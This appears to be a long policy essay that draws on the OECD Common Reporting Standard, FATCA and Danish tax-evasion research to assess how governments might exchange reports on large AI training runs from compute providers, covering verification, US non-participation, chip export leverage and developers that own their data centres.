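| Whether the customer was training a model | Patterns of chip and network activity | Training that the customer has disguised as other work |

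Someone other than the provider has to count the installed chips, because every later calculation depends on that number. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests that looking at the racks is not enough and that inspectors should make the machines they select perform a calculation.

Partner governments could supply evidence too, as they do in the yearly comments on CRS data. The European Commission receives developers' own figures for the computing used to train their largest models. A foreign provider's billing records give an upper limit on the computing a developer could have done there. If a developer told the Commission that it had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider's report allowed for at most 5 × 10^24, then either the provider had understated its hours or the developer had also used another provider, and reviewers could ask which. Reviewers could not make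 this comparison when the same company owns the data centre and trains the model, because both figures would come from that company.

Penalties would have to be much larger than those in the Cayman Islands. A fine of USD 12 000 would not deter a cloud company that earns USD 260 million from one training run. The regulator would need something like the EU's fines on AI developers, which rise with turnover, or the power to stop a provider from buying more chips.

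### Skill, rivalry and time

Checking a bank's files takes patience and a good knowledge of the CRS. Tax administrations already employ auditors, but the Global Forum has still had to train them. It has given a model manual for CRS audits to 88 jurisdictions, and since 2024 more than 620 officials from 114 jurisdictions have attended its events on supervising institutions. To check a compute provider, an inspector would have to understand how software divides work among thousands of chips and recognise when someone has edited the logs. Few regulators employ engineers with these skills, and the companies they would inspect are trying to hire the same people. Countries could share a small team of experts, since there would be few sites to visit.

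Rivalry is harder to deal with. A French tax official who reviews Singapore has no reason to want its system to fail, since France benefits if Singapore's banks report accurately. But an American reviewer in a Chinese data centre could learn what chips it has, who uses them and how the company protects them. China would presumably refuse the visit or restrict it so much that the reviewer could verify little, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese reviewer.

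A host government could have the right to reject individual reviewers, or the reviewers could come from countries without leading AI developers. Foreign reviewers could also choose which machines and invoices to check, then watch the host's own inspectors check them. The reviewers could work with totals and coded customer names, and ask for a real name only when the figures were inconsistent. Each restriction protects the host's secrets but also makes it easier for a dishonest host to cheat. These arrangements would probably satisfy allies who already trust each other's inspectors, but they seem unlikely to convince a government that expects to be deceived.

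Peer review might also work less well with few members. The Global Forum can choose assessors from 45 jurisdictions and put their reports before a committee of 30. If only eight governments exchanged compute reports, each would often review a government that would soon review it, and both might prefer to be lenient.

The CRS reviews have also been slow. The first exchanges took place in 2017, the Global Forum published its first ratings for practice in 2022, and the results of the visits were not due until 2026. The visits alone follow a three-year schedule. If the computing used for the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in that time. A reviewer could find a reporting system adequate at the first visit and return to find much larger data centres.

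Document reviews can be faster than site visits. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) presents the ninth annual review of the exchange of multinational companies' tax reports, which covered 142 jurisdictions in one year. The review examines laws, exchange arrangements, and the confidentiality and use of the reports. A compute exchange could review the same matters every year and have national inspectors compare providers' reported chip-hours with their installed chips each quarter. Foreign reviewers could then visit only new data centres and providers whose figures don't agree.

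## How governments were brought in, and why the United States stayed out

Switzerland, Liechtenstein and the Cayman Islands are among the jurisdictions that now let foreign officials judge how they supervise banks. All three had long earned money by keeping account data from foreign tax offices, and Swiss law had made it a crime since the 1930s for bankers to reveal their customers' affairs. A financial centre that gave up secrecy on its own could expect to lose customers to competitors, so each had a reason to wait for the others. Between 2008 and 2014, the United States and a group of large European countries made waiting more expensive than joining.

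### From the bank scandals to a 30% tax

News broke in early 2008 that German intelligence had bought stolen customer records from LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family, and German prosecutors began raiding taxpayers' homes. Around the same time, a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS told American investigators how the bank helped Americans hide money. UBS admitted this in February 2009 and paid USD 780 million. That August, Switzerland agreed to hand over details of about 4 450 accounts. After a Swiss court ruled against the transfer, the Swiss parliament had to approve the agreement before the data could be sent.

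The financial crisis had meanwhile left governments short of money. In April 2009 the G20 leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over, and the OECD published a list of jurisdictions that had not done enough to cooperate. A jurisdiction could improve its position on the list by signing at least 12 agreements to exchange information on request. Several financial centres reached 12 partly by signing agreements with each other, which had little effect on their business because few of their customers lived in the other centres.

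The US Congress passed FATCA in March 2010. If a foreign financial institution refuses to report its American customers' accounts, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from American sources must withhold 30% and send the money to the US tax authority.

A bank that refused and held USD 10 billion of American bonds paying 4% a year would lose 30% of its USD 400 million in annual interest, or USD 120 million. Customers with no connection to the United States would lose money too if the bank held some of the bonds for them. Congress also wanted to withhold 30% of the proceeds when such an institution sold American securities, which would have taken USD 3 billion if the bank had sold all its bonds. The US Treasury abandoned this part in 2018, before it took effect. A bank could avoid the tax by giving up American investments, but few international banks could afford to.

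The tax fell on institutions, so the United States did not need the consent of their governments. But a bank that obeyed FATCA could break its own country's secrecy or data protection laws. Governments therefore negotiated agreements with the United States to protect their banks. Under the more common type, Model 1, the bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data to the United States. Under Model 2, which Switzerland and Japan chose, the bank reports directly to the US tax authority with its government's permission. According to the EU Tax Observatory, such agreements covered 113 countries by 2022.

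### About 100 commitments in one year

A bank that had already searched its records for Americans could search for French or Indian customers at much lower extra cost. Under Model 1, its government also had a law for collecting the data and a system for sending them abroad. Data reported under the CRS follow the same route.

Governments that had given data to the United States found it hard to refuse their neighbours. If an EU member state cooperates more widely with a country outside the EU, a 2011 directive entitles the other members to the same cooperation. Luxembourg and Austria, which had defended bank secrecy within the EU for years, therefore weakened their legal position when they agreed to give data to the United States. In April 2013 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, which had helped to design the Model 1 agreement, announced that they would exchange similar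 data among themselves. The G20 and the OECD, inspired by FATCA, endorsed automatic exchange the same year, according to *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025).

The Global Forum then asked its members to commit to a timetable, but let developing countries without a financial centre choose their own dates. The OECD says around 100 jurisdictions promised in 2014 to start exchanging in 2017 or 2018. A common timetable reduced each financial centre's fear of losing customers, because its main competitors would give up secrecy at about the same time. Another 27 jurisdictions have committed since then, and 97% of the jurisdictions whose start date has arrived have begun exchanging.

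It is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed. The United States wanted data on Americans, so FATCA gave foreign banks no reason to report their French customers. But the threat of the tax had already removed the legal and practical barriers to reporting, which left European governments with much less to ask for. Without that threat, the financial centres would probably have gone on offering exchange on request, as they had in 2009.

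Money can still move to countries that have made no commitment. The Global Forum looks for "jurisdictions of relevance", whose absence could put participating countries at a disadvantage. It expects each one it identifies to join by a set date, even a developing country that could otherwise have chosen its own. Thailand, which the Global Forum identified as relevant, started in 2023 with 33 partners and had 67 by 2025. Jordan and Montenegro were also due to start in 2023 but had sent nothing by 2025. Morocco volunteered to start in 2025 but missed that date. The Global Forum then identified it as relevant and now expects it to start by 2028.

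The Global Forum cannot fine a country that ignores it, but the EU can put the country on the list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions that it has published since 2017. Member states may then tax payments to the country more heavily or refuse to let companies deduct them. A small financial centre that depends on European business has good reason to avoid being listed. But Trinidad and Tobago, which was supposed to start exchanging data in 2018, spent years on the list and had still sent none by 2025.

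Even governments that are willing to adopt changes need time to do so. The OECD updated the CRS in 2023 to cover electronic money and add reporting fields. Of the 124 jurisdictions that have to adopt the changes, 84 plan to start exchanging the new data in 2027. The other 40 plan to take one to three years longer, mostly to change their laws.

### What the United States sends back

The United States has never joined the CRS, although the EU Tax Observatory calls it the world's largest financial centre. It has exchanged data under FATCA since 2015. Some of its FATCA agreements give the partner country no data in return. Others, called Model 1A agreements, promise data on accounts that the partner's residents hold in American institutions, but much less than the United States receives.

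Suppose Marta Reis had accounts in both Singapore and Miami. Portugal would learn much less about the American one.

| Information for Portugal | From Singapore under the CRS | From the United States under Model 1A |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and account number | Yes | Yes |
| Interest on a personal deposit account | Yes | Yes, if it is more than USD 10 a year |
| Balance at the end of the year | Yes | No |
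| Dividends | From any country | From American sources only |
| Proceeds from selling investments | Yes | No |
| The person behind a passive company | Yes | No |

Portuguese officials could tax the interest from Miami, but they would not see Reis's EUR 80 000 balance there, which might lead them to undeclared earnings. If she put the money into a company with an ordinary American deposit account, they would receive nothing, because Model 1A covers such accounts only when an individual holds them. Some other income would also fall outside the rules, such as income from shares in a Japanese company held through an American broker.

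According to the OECD, the United States acknowledges in the Model 1A agreements that it needs to reach an equivalent level of exchange, and makes a political commitment to adopt regulations and support legislation to get there. The agreements set no date, and a partner country has no practical way to enforce the promise, because refusing to report Americans' accounts would expose its own banks to the 30% tax.

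Boas and colleagues cite studies suggesting that after the CRS some owners moved assets to countries outside it, most notably the United States. They also found that Canadians and Brazilians hold little wealth in CRS accounts relative to their total household wealth, and suggest that these people may hold more in the United States. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers worked from national totals and international banking statistics and could not see the American accounts.

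### The American reasons

American officials can fairly reply that the United States set the pattern other countries copied. FATCA came before the CRS and already gives the United States the data it wants on its own taxpayers. Joining the CRS would give American banks a second set of rules to follow, with no obvious new revenue for the American government. The banks would have to establish the tax residence of millions of foreign customers for the benefit of other countries' tax offices.

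The administration also can't deliver equal treatment without Congress. President Obama's budgets repeatedly asked for a law requiring banks to report the balances of foreign customers, among other details, but Congress did not pass one. In 2012 the Treasury did what it could under existing law and required banks to report deposit interest paid to residents of countries with which the United States has an agreement to exchange tax information. Bankers' associations in Florida and Texas sued unsuccessfully to block the requirement, arguing that customers from unstable countries would withdraw their money for fear that corrupt officials or criminals at home would obtain the data.

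That fear has some basis, as the Bulgarian theft shows, but the CRS addresses it with the confidentiality assessment and the right to suspend exchange. The cost to banks is a weaker argument when more than 100 other jurisdictions, many of them much poorer, have accepted it. Foreign deposits benefit American banks, and no other government can pressure the United States with a tool like the 30% tax. The EU has not put the United States on its list, although other countries outside the CRS have had to commit to it or face listing. The lack of any penalty probably explains the US position better than the legal obstacles do, since Congress could remove those obstacles.

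### Where the AI chips are

The tax exchange can function without the United States because other countries hold a large share of the world's foreign accounts. Computing power for AI is much more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries around 10%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and companies have built many large data centres since then. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the United States ranks first and China second.

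An exchange without the United States would therefore miss most of the largest training runs. It might still catch runs in Europe, the Gulf states or South-East Asia, where a developer could go to avoid stricter rules at home. If neither the United States nor China took part, members could see only a small fraction of the computing that worried them.

Even if the United States joined, an exact copy of the tax rule would not cover the training runs that American developers carry out at home. Under the CRS, a country sends abroad only the accounts of people who live elsewhere. When an American developer trains a model in Texas, the customer and the provider are in the same country, so no other government would receive a report. The exchange would cover only customers who use providers abroad, and most of the leading developers don't need to. To learn about a run in Texas, other countries would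 need the United States to agree to report its own companies' runs to them, and the CRS has never required anything like this of a government.

Unlike the United States, China takes part in the CRS, and it sent data to 81 partners in 2025. It has an obvious reason to take part, because its wealthy residents hold money abroad and their income is taxable at home. A Chinese official might expect a similar benefit from an AI exchange if it brought reports on American models. The United States would have to supply most of the information and could expect little in return that its own agencies don't already try to find out.

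### What could replace the withholding tax

FATCA worked because foreign banks needed American investments and the United States could withhold tax on what those investments paid out. The closest equivalent to those investments in AI is the advanced chip. American companies design most of the chips that developers use for large training runs, and the US government already decides which countries may buy them.

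The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres already has a reach close to FATCA's. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement applies to chips that have already left the United States, even if their current holder had no part in the original sale. National Law Review explains that an owner who later starts to use the chips in a restricted way must get permission first. A foreign data centre therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying from a local dealer, just as a foreign bank could not avoid FATCA by buying American bonds in London.

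American officials also have their own version of the "jurisdictions of relevance" process, but they make the decisions alone. BIS can add countries to the five for which the rule already requires chip licences. The US Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The department could respond by restricting imports or by adding names to the Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, according to The Vanguard USA.

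FATCA's 30% tax was a threat meant to make institutions report, and those that did report did not have to pay it. BIS, by contrast, mainly wants to deny computing power to Chinese companies. It could instead offer chips to any country that agrees to collect reports on large training runs and share them with other members. Countries that want data centres but have no advanced chip industry, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, would have strong reasons to accept. BIS would need clear authority from Congress to make this offer, since courts could find that even its present rule exceeds its powers.

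Threatening to withhold chips would be less effective against China, because the United States has withheld most of its best chips from Chinese buyers for several years and Chinese companies have been developing their own. The US government could offer to relax its restrictions in return for reports, but members of Congress who want tighter controls would object, and the United States would have to trust Chinese reports that its inspectors could not easily check.

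No country has comparable power over the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. In principle, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand training-run reports before allowing exports. But both depend on American military protection, and their countries would lose a great deal of business by withholding exports.

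The EU has a more realistic option because it can set conditions on access to its market, as the AI Act already does for developers. A new law could require cloud companies with European customers to report very large training runs in their data centres outside Europe. The Commission would then get data on runs in Texas without an agreement with the US government, much as the United States got data on Swiss accounts by pressuring Swiss banks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be reluctant to leave Europe, but the law would not cover a developer with its own data centre and no European business.

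The United States would probably retaliate against a European demand for reports on American data centres. In 2025 members of Congress proposed an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to American companies, including parts of a global minimum tax that the OECD had designed. Congress dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from those parts. The European demand could easily end the same way. China can also put pressure on the United States, for example by restricting exports of minerals for chipmaking. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026. China has used such measures in disputes over trade and chip restrictions, and it wants chips more than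 it wants reports on American training runs.

### The accord and the dialogue of 2026

The US government has preferred voluntary promises from American companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, under which each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive reports.

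None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government how much computing it used. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law, but until then no agency can compel a company to keep its commitments.

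The list of signatories also matters for reports from compute providers. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore covers Google but not Microsoft or Amazon, the other two best-known cloud companies. It deals with companies that train and deploy models, and places no duties on companies as providers of computing power.

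The agreement between the United States and China came four days earlier. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither arrangement involves sending records on a fixed date, and the incident channel is closer to spontaneous exchange.

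Even the channel lacks important details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, thinks a hotline could help if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems and the affected government suspected a deliberate attack. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November talks that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful, but neither country would learn from it which models the other is training.

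Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American chip rule took effect, but announced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for joint work against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that two Chinese ministries had objected to the chip rule. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

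President Trump has also ruled out much of what an exchange would require. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk to China, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sharing reports on training runs would demand less than a treaty limiting them, but the US government would still have to collect data it does not collect now and give some of it to a rival. After more than a decade, it has not agreed to send its closest allies the balances of their residents' US bank accounts.

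## What the exchange changed and where hidden money went

Even without the United States, the exchange covers enough financial centres to have changed how people hide money. The OECD's count of 171 million accounts does not measure that change, because many owners had always declared their accounts, and anyone who emptied an account before the first exchange in 2017 left no record in the data. Researchers have therefore turned to international banking statistics and Danish tax records.

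### Bank deposits before and after

Central banks collect figures on how much the residents of each country hold in banks abroad. Economists can use them to compare, for example, French deposits in Swiss banks before and after the two countries began exchanging data. They can then compare the change with that for pairs of countries that had not yet begun. The 2025 report by Boas and colleagues summarises four studies of deposits in tax havens (financial centres with low taxes and a history of secrecy), in which the estimated fall in deposits ranges from 12% to 35%.

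The banking statistics don't show whether the owners started paying tax. A deposit can leave Jersey because its owner has moved it to her home country and declared it, or because she has spent it on a flat in London. The statistics also record only the immediate holder, so a French resident's savings count as Panamanian if they are in the name of a Panamanian company.

The effect seems to depend on how strictly the haven enforces its rules. The EU Tax Observatory cites research by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, who found that strict enforcement increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73%. They found no response to the CRS where enforcement was weak. The peer reviewers therefore had good reason to worry about jurisdictions with complete laws but little supervision.

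The OECD cites a 20% fall in financial investments in international financial centres, consistent with the deposit studies. But the EU Tax Observatory concludes that the world's total offshore wealth has not fallen since the CRS began, and that only the part hidden from tax offices has shrunk. Deposits are one form of wealth, and their owners can exchange them for shares or move them to another centre. An owner can also start declaring the money she keeps in Switzerland, which reduces evasion without changing the offshore total. A fall in offshore investment is therefore a poor measure of the CRS's success.

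### What Danish tax records reveal

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) tracked individual account owners in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*. The Danish tax agency gave them every report it had received from foreign institutions under the CRS and FATCA for 2016 to 2019, which they linked to tax returns, wealth records and cross-border bank transfers. A Dane with a hidden account could bring the money home, start declaring it, or keep hiding it and risk detection, and the researchers measured each response.

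To detect money returning to Denmark, the researchers compared two kinds of transfer from tax havens to Danish residents: those from accounts the recipients owned, and those from other people's accounts, such as payments of wages and fees, which the CRS gave people no reason to change. The two followed parallel trends from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from recipients' own accounts roughly doubled relative to the others. Transfers from countries that were not havens showed no similar shift.

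Danes brought home about DKK 10.5 billion (EUR 1.4 billion) because of the CRS. Almost all of the increase came from the wealthiest 1% of taxpayers, and all of it came from the roughly 5% of recipients who moved more than DKK 500 000 (about USD 80 000) in a single year. Much of this happened before countries had exchanged any data, so the announcement alone led some owners to move their money.

The money that people brought home to Denmark had almost certainly been hidden. For every DKK 100 they brought back, the wealth on record in Denmark rose by about DKK 100, while the foreign wealth they declared did not fall. After three years, they were paying about DKK 2 more in income tax each year for every DKK 100 brought home, or some DKK 200 million a year for Denmark as a whole.

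Other owners left their money abroad and began to declare it. The number of Danes who reported foreign financial income rose from about 15 000 in 2015 to almost 50 000 in 2020. The researchers attribute about 30 000 of them to the CRS, assuming that the slow growth of earlier years would otherwise have continued. Most declared small amounts, but the underlying wealth totalled about DKK 6 billion.

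Letters to taxpayers also helped. In 2018 the agency told some taxpayers by letter that it knew about their foreign accounts. In the peak month, 8% of the recipients corrected an old return, compared with under 1% of similar people who received no letter. The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so the letters may not account for the whole difference.

The third response required audits. The researchers identified 3 655 taxpayers whose foreign banks had reported at least DKK 5 000 more income than the taxpayers had declared, and the agency audited 543 of them. The researchers estimate that 78% of the 3 655 had declared too little, but that only about half of the gap between reported and declared income was evasion. Bank errors and entries in the wrong box of the tax return explained much of the rest.

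The researchers then estimated that, without the CRS, Danes would have hidden about DKK 27 billion in accounts in their own names. An older method using global investment data gave nearly the same figure.

| What happened to the wealth | DKK billion | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it home | 10.5 | 38% |
| Owners began to declare it | 6.0 | 22% |
| Owners still did not declare it, but the tax agency could find it by audit | 3.6 | 13% |
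| It remained out of reach | About 7 | 27% |

The first three rows add up to 73%, which is the source of the widely quoted claim that the exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Audits in the experiment recovered only part of the amount in the third row. Counting only money on which owners now pay tax gives 64%. Statistical uncertainty in the three responses gives a range of 54% to 93%.

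These figures leave out accounts in the names of companies, which hold almost half of the household wealth reported to Denmark. A small number of audits of such companies suggested a similar rate of evasion. The result may still be too optimistic for other countries, because Denmark has unusually full records and a capable tax agency. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less.

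### The EUR 135 billion

Global Forum members also report identifying at least EUR 135 billion in additional revenue since 2009, including EUR 48 billion in developing countries, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. The OECD has not always given the same starting date for this total, but 2009 is probably right because its regional reports count from then and roughly agree with the total. *Further advances on tax transparency brought Asian countries EUR 1.6 billion* (2026) gives Asia EUR 25.7 billion, or 18%, which implies a world total of about EUR 143 billion. *Steady progress on tax transparency increasingly translates into domestic revenue rewards* (2026) gives Latin America EUR 29 billion, or 21%, which implies about EUR 138 billion.

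A total that begins in 2009 includes eight years before the first CRS exchanges. It also includes money from exchange on request, offshore investigations, and voluntary disclosure programmes, in which governments let people declare hidden wealth on lenient terms. Some of those people came forward because they expected their banks to report them, and others because they had seen what happened to the customers of LGT and UBS. The total in the reports is also revenue that governments have "identified", and they may not collect all of it.

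The total can also be too low, because officials identify nothing when an owner quietly brings money home and pays tax on it from then on. Participants in Denmark's 2012 and 2013 disclosure programme accounted for only about DKK 0.2 billion of the DKK 10.7 billion that Danes brought home, so a count of what such programmes raised would have missed nearly all of the Danish response.

Governments reported EUR 4 billion in 2024, of which developing countries accounted for 70%. The average since 2009 is more than EUR 8 billion a year. The decline would make sense if much of the early money was back tax, which owners pay once. A government cannot work out from the total or the yearly sums what it would gain by joining.

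### Reports that a tax office cannot use

In 2021, the European Court of Auditors examined the exchange of tax information between EU member states. The Court concluded that the system was well established but that governments needed to do more to ensure the quality of the data and to use what they received.

Later figures support this, although few governments publish any. For the 2025 report, Boas and colleagues asked 34 governments for totals, and 19 refused or didn't reply. Some governments argued that the exchange agreements allowed them to share data only with tax authorities, although a national total reveals nothing about any taxpayer. The researchers collected figures for 16 countries covering USD 3.55 trillion, about 30% of the amount reported worldwide.

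On average, companies and other entities held only 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the money. Tax offices are much better at identifying people than entities. Belgium could match 95% of all reports to a taxpayer but only 72% of those on entities, while Germany matched 82% of all reports and 39% of those on entities. In Denmark and the United Kingdom, only about 60% of reports on passive companies contained usable information about the person behind the company.

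The reported balances also count some money twice. If a couple share an account, the bank reports the full balance for each of them. When Danish officials removed such duplicates, individuals' total reported wealth in financial centres fell by 41%. Boas and colleagues compared individuals' reported wealth in these centres with separate estimates of offshore wealth for five countries. The CRS appeared to cover 70% of the estimated wealth on average, but only 54% if the Danish correction also holds for the three countries that had not removed duplicates.

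About a quarter of the foreign banks that reported to Denmark, nearly all of them small, sent only reports that the Danish tax agency could not match to anyone. The agency would soon take this up with a Danish bank, but it has no power to do so with a bank in another country.

Other reports never arrive. The Danish researchers looked for people who had sent money to or from their own account abroad in both 2019 and 2020, and who must therefore have owned the account at the end of 2019. They found 20 383 of them, but the agency could match only 48% to a report from the right country. For reports on individuals in general, the match rate was 68%. If matching worked equally well for both groups, the share with no report at all was:

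(68 − 48) / 68 = about 30%

The missing accounts were probably smaller than average, since they held an estimated 17% of the group's foreign wealth. The sample was not a random selection of Danes with foreign accounts, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Even a complete and accurate report has no effect until somebody acts on it. Norway made little use of its CRS data before 2022, partly because the data came too late or did not clearly identify the owner. It has since concentrated its audits on very rich taxpayers. In Slovenia, owners had already declared 19.7% of the accounts that foreign institutions reported for 2023. The rest give officials many accounts to check, but they are not all evidence of evasion, because Slovenian law requires people to declare only certain types of account.

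### Why a report from the bank works

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) report the best-known test of what makes people pay tax in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. They worked with the Danish tax agency to study more than 40 000 income tax filers. The agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers.

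The auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.23% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported to the agency. For self-employment income, which third parties usually don't report, the rate was around 40%. The threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they could report, but not more of the income that third parties reported. Danish wage earners had less opportunity to cheat than the self-employed, so their higher compliance does not show that they were more honest.

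An employer has even less reason than a bank to hide a payment, because it deducts wages from its own taxable profit and would pay more tax if it understated them. The tax office also has the figure before the taxpayer files. The Danish tax agency prints domestic third-party figures on each person's return in advance, so a taxpayer who changes one knows that the agency has the original.

An employer and a worker can defeat the system by agreeing to keep part of the wages off the books. This is easier in a small business, where few people need to keep the secret. A large company needs payroll records to function, and any one of its many employees could reveal that the records are false.

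The CRS extends third-party reporting across borders, where it is less effective than it is domestically. Foreign institutions reported DKK 540 million in interest and dividends to Denmark for 2019. The audits suggest that Danes failed to declare at least DKK 87 million of it, or 16%. This undeclared share is far below that for self-employment income but many times that for income reported by domestic third parties.

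The Danish researchers suggest that some people may not yet have known about the reports in 2019, in which case evasion should fall over time. A more lasting cause, they say, is that the agency cannot print foreign figures on tax returns automatically, because some are wrong and others need complicated adjustments for tax already paid abroad. In 2019, foreign institutions misreported an estimated DKK 43 million of income. About 40% of this had the wrong amount or currency, and 14% belonged to people who did not live in Denmark. The agency must check such cases by hand, and taxpayers can guess that it won't check them all.

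### Property, crypto-assets and second passports

The CRS covers only financial accounts, so people can avoid a report by moving their money into other assets. The EU Tax Observatory estimates that some USD 45 billion, about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British real estate. No bank reports a London house to the owner's home country, even if she rents it out. The original rules also left out crypto-assets such as Bitcoin.

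People could also keep their financial assets and change who had to report them. Bomare and Collin, whose work the EU Tax Observatory summarises, studied leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there, because the rules passed that duty to investment funds, trustee companies, brokers and other firms that held accounts at the bank for their clients.

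A rich client can sometimes control the firm that has to report on him. If his investment company counts as a financial institution and is in a participating country, he may be responsible, through its directors, for reporting on himself. The EU Tax Observatory says this turns third-party reporting into a form of self-reporting, and wants banks to report every account they maintain.

Companies can also call themselves active businesses to keep the people behind them out of the reports. The owner first declares the company's status, and the bank is supposed to check that against what it knows of the company's income, but a bank that wants to keep the customer has little reason to check carefully.

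Some account owners avoided being reported to their home country by appearing to live elsewhere. Several governments sell citizenship, sometimes for as little as USD 100 000. A German resident with a new Caribbean passport and an address on the island may persuade a bank to send his report there instead of to Germany. Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in tax havens from countries with such schemes rose by about 50% after the schemes began. The OECD now lists the riskiest schemes, and banks must consider the list when a customer's papers come from one of those countries.

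Money could also move to the United States, as the deposit studies suggest some did. Danish evidence indicates that Danes used all these routes together less than they disclosed their money. But the people most likely to use the routes are wealthy enough to pay for advice, and the 27% that remained out of reach in Denmark probably includes their money.

### How long it took to widen the rules

The OECD completed its first full revision of the CRS in 2023, nine years after publishing the standard. The OECD says the last governments may not begin exchanging data under the revised standard until 2030.

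Besides covering electronic money, the amended CRS adds information about each account, such as whether the customer has given a valid self-certification and how many people share the account. A tax office can use the number of joint holders to remove the duplicates that inflated the Danish total.

To apply the changes, each government must amend its domestic law, sign an addendum to the MCAA and update its software for version 3.0 of the schema. Banks needed the new law by the start of 2026 to collect data for a 2027 exchange. More than 60 jurisdictions had signed the addendum by late 2025, and about 80 by October 2026, according to Dnews. Ukraine joined in September 2026, its finance ministry announced, only two years after it began exchanging data under the original rules.

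Crypto-assets needed a separate text, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), which the OECD published in 2023 alongside amendments to the CRS. Adding crypto-assets to the list of reportable accounts would not have been enough, because the CRS relies on institutions that hold customers' assets. An owner of Bitcoin can keep the digital key that controls it at home, with no institution involved.

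| | CRS | Crypto-asset framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Institutions that hold or manage financial assets | Businesses that exchange crypto-assets for customers, such as trading platforms and brokers |
| Where they report | Where the institution is resident or has a branch | In the country to which the business has the strongest link, starting with its tax residence |
| Main figures | Balance at the end of the year, and income | The year's purchases, sales and transfers for each type of asset |
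| Existing customers | The bank can often rely on its records | Every customer must give a self-certification |

The year's transactions matter more than a year-end balance because a customer can move her crypto-assets to a private wallet on 30 December and move them back in January. The platform must also report the total that each customer sent to addresses it doesn't recognise as belonging to another service. The customer's tax office then knows she has assets outside the system, though nobody will report what she does with them next.

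The first exchanges are due in 2027, and other governments will follow in 2028. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to the framework, according to the EU Tax Observatory. Bitcoin was already five years old when the OECD published the CRS in 2014, and it will be 18 when the first exchanges are due.

Real estate has taken longer still. Under a new multilateral agreement, governments will exchange "readily available" information about who owns property and what income it brings, meaning data they already hold, for instance in land registers or tax records. No bank or other third party will file reports in a common form, so a country with a poor land register will have little to send. The EU Tax Observatory counted 50 countries that had committed to the agreement and expected exchanges to begin in 2028. The start date is now 2029, 16 years after the shift of hidden money into British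 property began.

### Developers that own their computers

The tax evidence supports reports from compute providers only when the provider is a third party. Companies rarely disclose exactly where they trained each model, so their public announcements and contracts give only a rough idea of what share of the largest training runs took place on the developer's own machines.

| Developer | Where it has mainly trained its models | Who would file the report |
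|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres, largely with chips it designs itself | The developer |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres | The developer |
| xAI | Its own data centres in and around Memphis | The developer |
| DeepSeek | Machines bought by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it | A company under the same control |
| Anthropic | Data centres of Amazon and Google | Two of its investors |
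| OpenAI | Data centres of Microsoft, and more recently of Oracle, CoreWeave and others | An investor, and some companies with a weaker interest |

Four of these six developers have mainly used computers owned by themselves or their corporate group. The other two have relied heavily on their investors' computers. OpenAI's contracts with companies such as Oracle come closest to the relationship between a bank and its customer, but even there the two sides' interests overlap. For example, when OpenAI signed a large contract with CoreWeave in 2025, it also received CoreWeave shares worth USD 350 million.

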